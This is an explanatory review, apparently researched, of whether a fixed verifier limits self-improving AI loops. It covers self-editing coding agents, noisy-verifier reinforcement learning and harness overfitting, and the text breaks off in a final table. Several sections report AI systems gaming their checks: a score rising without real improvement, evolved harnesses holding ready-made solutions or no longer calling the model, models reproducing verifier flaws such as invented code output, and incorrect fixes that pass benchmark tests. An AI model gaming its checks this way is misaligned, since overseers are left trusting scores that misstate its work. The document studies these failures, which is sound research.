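# Does a fixed verifier limit how far a self-improving system can go, and can automatically added tests and lint rules raise the limit?

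## Self-improvement loops and the checks that steer them

A self-improving system is software that proposes changes to itself, or to the work it produces, and keeps the changes that pass an outside check. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that an "intelligence explosion" would begin once machines could design better machines, but the subject stayed mostly theoretical for decades. Large language models (LLMs) can read and write program code, so a university group can now experiment with self-improvement for a few thousand dollars.

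A self-improvement loop starts from the current version of something, such as a program. A proposer, usually an LLM, writes a changed version. A verifier then judges the change, and may do so by running the new version against a set of tests. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one or joins a store of candidates; otherwise the loop discards it. The next round starts from the versions that were kept. The loop does not require an explanation of why a change works. Even if nine out of ten proposed changes are bad, the system will still improve, provided the verifier picks out the good one.

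A self-improvement loop depends heavily on its verifier, which here means any procedure outside the proposer that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed change ("check" means the same thing). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "verifier" only for evaluators with soundness guarantees and calls learned or prompted ones judges. The wider sense is more useful for a question about limits, because an unreliable judge steers a loop just as a proof checker does.

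The loop can improve a single piece of code. For example, an LLM rewrites a slow sorting routine, and tests and a timer are used to compare the versions. After fifty rounds, the routine is faster, but the LLM hasn't changed. The loop can also improve the agent's own program. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop with tools, and the material around the model (prompts, tool definitions, memory, stopping rules) is its harness or scaffolding. The harness is ordinary text, so the agent can edit it like any other file. Finally, the loop can change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model writes many solutions, the verifier discards the failures, and further training on the rest changes the weights.

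The demands on the verifier depend on whether the loop changes its own proposer. A loop that improves a sorting routine leaves the proposer no stronger than when it started. When a loop edits the proposer's harness or weights, each accepted change becomes part of the next proposer. Any mistake the verifier misses then affects later proposals too, and the proposer may become steadily more capable while the verifier does not improve.

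### Tests, lint rules and learned graders

In software the most common verifier is a test suite. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides a test into an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Since the program is whichever version is being judged, a test amounts to an input plus an oracle. The review's running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Giving it the year 1900 is easy, but the oracle is hard because something has to supply the knowledge that 1900 was not a leap year.

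*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires an oracle only to determine whether a given test should pass or fail on a given revision of the code, not to specify the whole program. It also notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, which is easy to forget when a test result is only a pass or fail.

A lint rule is an automatic check that flags a forbidden pattern in source text without running the program. A typical Python lint rule flags an error handler that catches every kind of error without reporting it. Because a lint rule checks the text, it covers branches that no test input ever reaches. But it doesn't compare the program's output with a correct answer, so a program can satisfy every lint rule in a project and still compute the wrong thing.

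A learned grader is a model, trained or simply prompted, that scores a piece of work. It can assess qualities that nobody knows how to write a test for, such as whether an explanation is clear. But its standard is stored in weights and a prompt, so an engineer can't find out what will pass by reading it, as they could with a test. They have to try examples, and the grader may give the same text different scores.

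### False accepts and false rejects

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. Suppose a programmer forgets the exception and writes a function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The test suite has four tests, for 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Right answer | Faulty function's answer | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
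| 1996 | leap | leap | yes |
| 2000 | leap | leap | yes |
| 2023 | not leap | not leap | yes |
| 2024 | leap | leap | yes |
| 1900 | not leap | leap | no |

The faulty function passes all four tests. This is a false accept, which means the verifier passes a change that is wrong or makes things worse. Four years picked at random would expose the bug only about 3% of the time, because the function is wrong for just three years in every 400. Adding 1900 to the suite catches this bug, but a function that accepts century years only when they are divisible by 1000 would pass all five tests and get 1600 wrong.

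A false reject is the opposite error, where the verifier refuses a correct or better change. If the suite's author forgets the 400-year exception and records 2000 as an ordinary year, the correct function fails. A function that omits the exception passes, so a single bad oracle produces both kinds of error. Software testers have their own names for these errors, which can be confusing. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failure that the oracle reports as a pass, which is a false accept here, and notes that an oracle can hardly rule out both errors at once.

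In a self-improvement loop, a verifier's false accepts usually do more harm than its false rejects, because later rounds build on the mistake. If the verifier occasionally rejects a good change, the proposer can resubmit it. But if the verifier rejects some kind of good change every time, resubmitting won't help.

### Three coding agents that edit themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, is the best-known theoretical design for a self-improving program, and its verifier is unusually strict. The program rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems. Three projects from 2025 replaced the proof with a benchmark, and all three used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem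 and edits the code, then hidden tests check whether the problem is fixed.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent (SICA for short) edit its entire codebase, including its prompts and tools. In each round the best agent so far looks through an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and implements it. The new agent then runs on the benchmarks and joins the archive. What scores it is a utility formula:

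U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The formula halves U if the agent runs out of time. An agent that fails a task instantly and for free scores 0.5, and so does one that solves it just inside the limit for $10. Presumably everyone would prefer the second agent. Even with a sensible-looking formula, the verifier can measure something other than the true objective, meaning what the designers want.

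Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA's score on a fixed random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks went from 17% to 53%. The score was 47% in round nine, fell to 27% in round thirteen and reached 53% in round fourteen. The 36-point rise is far too large to be noise, but the exact figure of 53% is uncertain. With 50 tasks, a score near one half has a standard error of about seven points, and 53% is the highest of sixteen scores on tasks that also helped to choose which agent did the editing. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. When they ran the loop on mathematics and science questions that the underlying model already answered well, it produced little improvement. The weights of the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini), the benchmark questions and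 the utility formula all stayed fixed.

Always building on the current best agent is risky because that agent may be a dead end. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive in which every agent retains some chance of becoming a parent. Parents are drawn at random, and each agent's weight is a steep S-shaped function of its benchmark score, divided by one plus the number of its working children. With the paper's settings, an agent that solves 50% of tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 20% when neither has children. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, their weights are nearly equal.

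The chosen parent edits its own code based on a suggestion from a separate model, which is given the log of one of the parent's failed tasks and the hidden tests for that task. The researchers looked for memorized answers in the resulting edits and found none. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Only about half of the children in the SWE-bench run met this condition. Benchmark scores then influence which members of the archive become parents, so the verifier acts mostly through the choice of parents.

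After 80 rounds, which took two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in use, up from 20.0% at the start. The figure was 23.0% without the archive and 39.0% when the original agent did all the editing. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks used to steer the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so some of the apparent gain was specific to the small set.

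Tasks not used for selection give better evidence of real improvement. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved there. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weak, with the score rising from 20.0% to 24.5%. The models, the benchmark and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. In a side experiment with a different scoring function, Zhang and colleagues observed gaming, in which the score rose without the improvement it was meant to measure.

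Both systems treat a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent will produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found it shaky. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores that guided SICA's and the Darwin Gödel Machine's choices had correlations of only 0.44 and 0.29 with the best result that an agent's descendants went on to achieve. Their own system edits the same kind of thing, an agent's codebase, but rates a potential parent by its whole family:

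family score = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants ÷ tasks attempted by them

This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with each prediction weighted by the amount of evidence behind it, and 0.51 without the weighting. A mediocre agent with promising descendants can thus be given further rounds. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a hopeless one early.

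The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA started from the same agent, at 40%, and reached 56.7%, 53.3% and 50.0% on the 60 tasks. These scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved, so the gaps are too small to give a clear ranking, and SICA's run was cut short by repeated errors. The difference in computation is more convincing, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 allocated processor-hours against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, with a stronger starting agent and the model GPT-5-mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then used the 207 tasks of a sister benchmark that do not overlap with SWE-bench Verified, and the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so the loop had found changes that were useful beyond the original benchmark. It found them by making better use of the benchmark's verdicts, while the benchmark,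 the success measure and the models did not change.

All these scores date from 2025 and come from models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of what such a loop would reach today. The designs have changed too. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for generating self-modifications editable as well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons between agents, whereas earlier systems used a single agent's run on one task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the evaluator change at set points in the search.

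That last step is still unusual. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. They place nearly all of the papers in their survey in the bounded group. Robeyns and colleagues did not exhaust their benchmarks in 15 rounds, but they expect future systems to run out of things to learn from a fixed set of benchmarks.

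Does a fixed verifier limit the true quality that the loop can reliably reach, however long it runs? If so, can the system raise that limit itself by writing new tests, new lint rules or a better grader?

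## The argument that a fixed check sets a ceiling

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, the Cambridge-led group behind the Red Queen Gödel Machine, argued in a July 2026 post that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". Their reason is that the self-improvement loop keeps only what scores higher, so once the agent gets full marks, nothing further counts as improvement.

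The argument rests on three premises:

1. The loop keeps only the changes that score higher.
2. The verifier cannot tell some better results from some worse ones.
3. Nothing else in the loop selects between those results.

If all three hold, the loop has no way to select the better of two results that get the same mark from the verifier. The loop's ceiling is the highest true quality it can reliably reach under a given verifier. A loop can always keep an excellent version by luck, so a single such version doesn't refute the argument.

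Real loops fit the first premise only roughly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for example, also keeps lower-scoring agents, although scores still guide the search.

The premise about what the verifier can distinguish is harder to reject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It notes that even Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. It also describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for the three self-editing agents. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. The attacker was looking for such fixes, so an ordinary agent would presumably find them less often.

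The conclusion also has some broad support. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided judgment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use evaluators at the top. This is only a correlation. The tasks with strong verifiers are mostly mathematics and code, where LLMs may also improve quickly for other reasons.

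### Saturation, blind spots and drift

People use "ceiling" for at least three different problems. The leap-year function and its four tests from earlier can illustrate all of them.

Saturation means every candidate gets full marks. The correct function and the one that omits the rule for century years both pass four tests out of four, so the loop cannot use the score to choose between them. Iacob and colleagues report that their search stalled this way when they kept the evaluation fixed, because every candidate in a strong population looked about the same. Saturation is at least easy to notice, and a score with no maximum, such as running speed, can postpone it.

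A blind spot is an error that the verifier doesn't check for, such as a calendar program's wrong answer for 1900. It can exist long before saturation. The program might pass 60 of its 100 tests, then 80, then 90, and improve each time, but if no test covers a century year, the rising score won't reveal the error.

Drift means that the score rises while true quality falls. Suppose the verifier also rewards speed, and the loop starts with the correct function. Deleting the century rule makes the function slightly faster, and it still passes all four tests, so the loop replaces the correct function with a wrong one. Extra rounds under drift therefore make the program worse, rather than just wasting money as they do under saturation.

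### How good is the accepted work?

Suppose that a share *p* of an LLM's proposals is correct, that the verifier passes every correct proposal, and that it also passes a share *a* of the wrong ones. Then:

correct share of accepted work = p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

If p = 0.2 and a = 0.1, then out of 100 proposals, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. The verifier passes all 20 correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so 71% of accepted proposals (20 of 28) are correct, compared with 20% of all proposals.

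In an idealised version of training on these verdicts, every answer that passes becomes more likely by the same factor, and the 72 that fail disappear. The correct answers and the accepted wrong ones stay in the ratio 20 to 8, so the LLM passes the verifier 100% of the time but is right only 71% of the time. Further training changes nothing, because every answer earns the same reward.

Training also changes *a*, the share of this particular LLM's wrong answers that pass. After training, the only wrong answers left are ones that pass, so *a* rises from 0.1 to 1. With the new value p = 0.71, the formula gives 71% again, rather than the 96% it would give if *a* were still 0.1.

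Skipping the training and asking the LLM for new answers until one passes doesn't help either. The accepted answer is correct 71% of the time, however many attempts it takes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues that false accepts limit this kind of resampling at any computing budget.

So far this looks like a limit set by the verifier. But give the same verifier a better LLM, with p = 0.5, and 50 of every 55 accepted proposals are correct, or 91%. The check alone does not fix the limit. The reason is clearer in terms of odds:

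odds of being correct after the check = odds before the check × 1/a

With a = 0.1, the verifier multiplies the odds by ten. Odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and even odds become 10 to 1. On a hard problem where only 2% of proposals are correct, the same verifier raises the share to 17%. To raise the share from 20% to 99% in one step, it would have to pass no more than about one in 400 wrong answers. Iacob and colleagues make a similar point, more cautiously than in their slogan, when they say that the plateau depends on both how good the system is and how well one measures improvement.

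However, a stronger LLM may make mistakes that are harder to detect. If p rises to 0.5 but *a* rises to 0.4, the correct share of accepted work is 71% again. Gupta and Joshi give a worse example, in which a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

The 71% figure depends on the verifier accepting the same wrong answers every time. If its errors were random and independent between rounds, a wrong answer that it accepted once would probably fail in the next round. The table shows both cases for p = 0.2 and a = 0.1, when each round trains the LLM to reproduce the previous round's accepted answers.

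| Round | Correct, with fresh errors | Correct, with repeated errors | Pass rate, with repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 71% | 100% |

Both loops start with the same error rate, but one has almost no ceiling and the other never gets past 71%. Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers a way to test this distinction. In RLVR, a model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic verifier marks each one, and training makes the better-marked answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the model's answers to the same problem.

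Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the errors are random. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers, and let J be the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then:

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model improves or gets worse. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the check's errors only slow the process down. If J is zero, the model has no systematic tendency to improve or get worse, and if J is below zero, it gets steadily worse. In the worked example J is 0.9, so the model would eventually stop giving wrong answers if the check's errors were random. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificial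 errors and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

In the equation, improvement also stops at w = 1, where the model never produces a correct answer. Even a flawless verifier then has nothing to reward, so the proposer also limits progress. Another of their results is that, among equally rewarded answers to one problem, GRPO tends to settle on whichever was most likely at the start. If a wrong answer always passes, real training would therefore probably end up with either that answer or a correct one on each problem, and overall accuracy could finish above or below 71%.

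Engineers can also correct for random errors if they know how common they are. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward with:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

where *b* is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. With a = 0.1 and b = 0, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as about −0.11. A wrong answer passes one time in ten, so its corrected reward averages zero, as it should. But a wrong answer that passes every time still earns the full reward of 1. Cai and colleagues say openly that their model assumes errors that don't depend on an answer's content, and that real verifiers can violate this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the reference answers were wrong in the same ways as the model, and there one of these corrections failed even with the true error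 rates.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much random verifier error training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With no reversals, the average score was 0.890. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the one- and two-point differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

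Reversing a whole group reverses its learning signal exactly, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average signal still points the right way at 60% of its strength. Errors on individual answers seemed to do more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with group errors, although the lower figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors every time a problem came up. Their experiments are much narrower in scope than the paper's title, and they state that the experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

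Other studies add conditions to the reassuring result. In one listed by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark despite reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, close to its 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a fixed training length and a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, and a slower learner may never catch up under those conditions.

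Repeated errors can affect learning differently from random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the error-free verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did false rejects, even extreme ones. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

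Repeated false accepts led to plateaus and collapses. In one training run, the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and learning stalled. The value of *a* changed during this run as it did in the worked example.

In other runs, the verifier passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, mostly went on to reason correctly, and levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% with the clean verifier. The two verifier errors are similar, but writing code and inventing its output interfered with the calculation.

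The error rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that could pass by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, but the results got worse, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot. An engineer who chooses a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed sample of answers could therefore choose the wrong one.

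These were planted errors on an arithmetic task, but verifiers with natural flaws can also produce drift. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which researchers used a learned grader of reasoning steps to reward a model, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. In another case, an LLM judge tended to reward phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The evidence is narrow, though, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

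Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a version of the ceiling for linear regression. In their loop, a model generates data, a verifier discards the points that lie too far from its own estimate, and the next model trains on the rest. The verifier accepts a point (x, y) when

|y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + s

where *c* is its estimate of the coefficients, *r* is its tolerance and *s* is an allowance for noise. Early rounds can help, because filtering removes random variation. In the long run, however, the model converges to *c*, whether or not *c* is right. A stricter tolerance changes how fast it gets there but not where it ends up.

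For instance, suppose the true coefficient is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 14 improves until it reaches 11, while one that starts at 10.2 gets worse until it reaches the same value. In this setting, a biased verifier limits how far a model can improve and also makes a model worse if it started closer to the truth than the verifier's estimate. Yi and colleagues also saw early gains level off or reverse in experiments with an image generator and a small language model, but the proof covers only the linear case.

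### Can anything besides the verifier improve the result?

The premise that nothing else selects between equally scored results is the weakest of the three, because a model that trains on accepted answers may learn a general method that also works on cases the verifier never checked.

Zhang measured how much this matters with a real, flawed test suite. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and a related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, one with rewards from the original tests and the other with rewards from the extra tests, and repeated each run five times. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on exercises that neither had seen.

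The original tests were too lenient and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. The share of false accepts stayed level from the first training steps. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes that passed the tests, much as in the worked example. There was no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests. Zhang could confirm only about 48% of the false accepts as wrong programs, so the original tests were somewhat better than the raw count suggests.

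On the unseen exercises, the model trained with a hundred tests per exercise finished just 0.2 points ahead of the model trained with three, and the plausible gap was at most 0.75 points, according to the analysis. This is good evidence that learners can generalise beyond what was scored, at least early on. However, Zhang used small models and only 400 training steps, and a ceiling has little effect on a model that is still far below it. A test suite that leaves out the hard cases would limit a stronger model more, because that model already gets the easy ones right.

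A more extreme result suggests the same thing but is harder to trust. Gupta and Joshi discuss an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps abilities the model already had. But the model could reconstruct more than half of the benchmark's problems from their openings, which suggests that it had seen them before. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, and other model families gained little or got worse.

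The loop's designers can also deliberately add a second source of selection. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at every tenth training step, and progress that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took the perfect verifier at every second step. The models usually kept producing whatever fooled the flawed verifier, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A fixed verifier with blind spots therefore need not set the loop's ceiling if something better occasionally judges the work. Even without such help, a solver can sometimes surpass a weak verifier.

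Making the verifier stricter is a less dependable remedy, because a verifier also limits the loop by rejecting correct work. In the worked example, if half of the correct proposals fail, the share of accepted proposals that are correct falls from 71% to 56% (10 of 18). Rejections do more damage when they follow a pattern. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) use the term "verification ceiling" in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* for the limit that model-written tests place on training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that had passed one, two, three or four such tests, with the same amount of data each time.

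Gureja and colleagues found that requiring two tests instead of one raised the average benchmark score by about three points, but requiring more than two lowered it. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems, partly because the tests for those problems were faulty. In a separate comparison, training on sets with more hard problems gave scores six points higher on average than training on sets with more easy ones, even though the filter let through programs that failed up to 40% of their tests. Lowering the pass mark helped only when the tests were thorough; with weak tests, it let in too many bad programs. So a verifier can limit a self-improving system by being too strict as well as too lenient, and the number of tests is weak evidence of which is happening.

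### Overfitting to a fixed benchmark

A loop that edits an agent's harness can raise the agent's score on a fixed benchmark by adapting the agent to the benchmark's particular tasks, without making it better at the general kind of work they represent.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether automatic harness evolution does better than trying each task several times. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, and gives every method five rounds. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. Sequential refinement makes five attempts, each building on the one before. Harness evolution rewrites a shared harness between rounds. The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

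| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, single attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |

Pass@5 is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solves. It is a fairer comparison than pass@1, where harness evolution trails parallel sampling by 12 points, because parallel sampling used the tests to pick a successful attempt among five. This is also why parallel sampling has the same score on both measures. On pass@5, harness evolution still comes last, 3 points behind parallel sampling and 8 behind sequential refinement. Most of harness evolution's apparent gain seems to come from having several attempts.

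Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the harness evolution search, 10 for choosing the best harness, and 34 for testing it. On the 34 test tasks, the evolved harness scored 63.2% on average, the same as the initial one. No individual model gained more than 1.2 points or lost more than 1.4, which is less than half a task either way.

Wang and colleagues read this as severe overfitting, and it may be, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement of a few points. When harness evolution ran on the full benchmark, it gained only about two points on pass@1, so there was not much improvement to lose. They also suggest another possible explanation, that a simple prompt and command-line access may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. In that case, no change to the harness would make much difference.

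*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It splits the gains from harness evolution into overfitting, extra computation at the time of use, and improvement that generalises, and on average attributes 89% of the gain to overfitting. Some evolved harnesses contained ready-made solutions, or recipes that exploited how the benchmark's problems were constructed. In the most extreme cases, the harness no longer called the LLM. Such a harness is in effect a very large false accept, because it passes the check but is useless for anything else.

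Held-out tasks do not always expose the problem. If all the tasks in a benchmark are constructed the same way, a trick that exploits the construction will work on the unseen tasks too. A strong proposer may also already know a famous benchmark and write that knowledge into the harness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* therefore warns that a gain on held-out tasks may reflect an artifact common to both parts of the benchmark. For that reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot is more convincing than a gain on further SWE-bench tasks would have been. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) guards against this problem during the search by drawing each batch of tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, which makes a trick specific to one benchmark less likely to succeed. Its evaluation also includes five further benchmarks that were not used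 in the first stage of the search.

Harness evolution did much better where there was more room to improve. Wang and colleagues also tried it on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent adapted its harness to each game separately and could write its own tools, such as one that compares successive screens. Compared with sequential refinement under the same budget, harness evolution raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The scoring rules stayed fixed, but the agents started far below full marks and the games gave them detailed feedback. Since each harness only had to work on the game it had adapted to, we can't tell from these gains whether the new tools would help in an unfamiliar game.

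## How a weak check can support a stronger solver

The main objection to the ceiling argument is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. If they try dividing by each prime in order, they need 23 divisions to reach 83, the first prime that divides 8,051 evenly. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A person who can multiply but has never learned to factor numbers could therefore check the answers of the world's best factoring programs.

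Computer scientists have a general version of this idea. Roughly, the class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. No one has proved whether a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly. This question is known as P versus NP, and most researchers expect the answer to be no.

Multiplication distinguishes every right answer to the factoring problem from every wrong one. The ceiling argument does not apply here, because it assumes that the verifier cannot distinguish some better results from some worse ones. Since the check never accepts a wrong answer, each extra attempt raises the chance of ending up with a correct one. A solver that is right on 2% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of finding a correct answer within 200 attempts, and the check will accept it. Training on the accepted answers can then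 raise the solver's success rate above 2%.

### Proof checkers and the rules of Go

The best-known case of a solver outgrowing its check is the board game Go. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it. A neural network plays complete games against itself, and a tree search looks ahead from each position to find better moves than the network would pick alone. When a game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces this quantity:

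loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖w‖²

Here *v* is the network's predicted result, *p* is the set of probabilities it gave to the possible moves, and π is the set that the search produced. The last term keeps the network's weights *w* small. So the network learns to predict who will win and to match the search's move probabilities.

A short program can apply the rules of Go, but the rules contain no strategy, so that program could not beat a beginner. Yet AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, became stronger than any human through self-play alone. This was possible because the check matches the true objective: the designers wanted a system that wins at Go, and the rules define winning.

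Self-play scores also don't saturate the way they can on a fixed test suite. The opponent improves along with the player, so winning gets harder even though the rules never change.

A proof checker such as Lean similarly confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by an allowed rule, without having to determine why anyone would try that step. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues note that a loop with a formal verifier can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement, but this doesn't guarantee progress. They also describe work by Lin on training a model to write code, in which the success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward was based on a verifiable right or wrong result.

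A proof checker also does not establish that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose an engineer wants a leap-year function with a proof of correctness, and writes the requirement as "for every year divisible by 400, the function returns leap". A function that returns "leap" for every year meets this requirement. The proof is trivial, and the checker correctly accepts it. The engineer forgot to specify which years are not leap years, and more careful proof checking will never reveal that omission. Go does not have this problem because its written rules define the game.

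### The generation-verification gap

Most tasks have no check as good as these, so researchers often ask an LLM to grade answers, including its own. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* argues that the classical argument about NP should be irrelevant to LLMs to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval. If a model answers by recalling similar text, checking may be no easier for it than solving. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that the models it tested were not reliably better at choosing between their own earlier answers than at producing an answer.

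Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much a verifier adds. Their generation-verification gap is the average true quality of the answers after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average true quality before:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The model *f* generates the answers and the model *g* verifies them. û_g is the score that *g* gives an answer, *w* turns that score into a weight, and f[w(û_g)] is *f* with each answer's probability adjusted by that weight. J is average true quality. For an accept-or-reject check, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The verifier in the earlier example raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 71%, a gap of 51 percentage points.

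Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the worked example, that is 51 out of 80, or 64%. The relative gap is fairer to strong models, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

To measure the gap, they sampled 128 answers per problem from a range of open models and had a model grade each answer once. On mathematics problems, medium and large models usually had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading. Several of the smallest models had no gap under nearly every grading method. Two other tasks gave more surprising results, shown here for three Qwen-2 models, each grading its own answers. The trivia figures use the better of two cut-offs.

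| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

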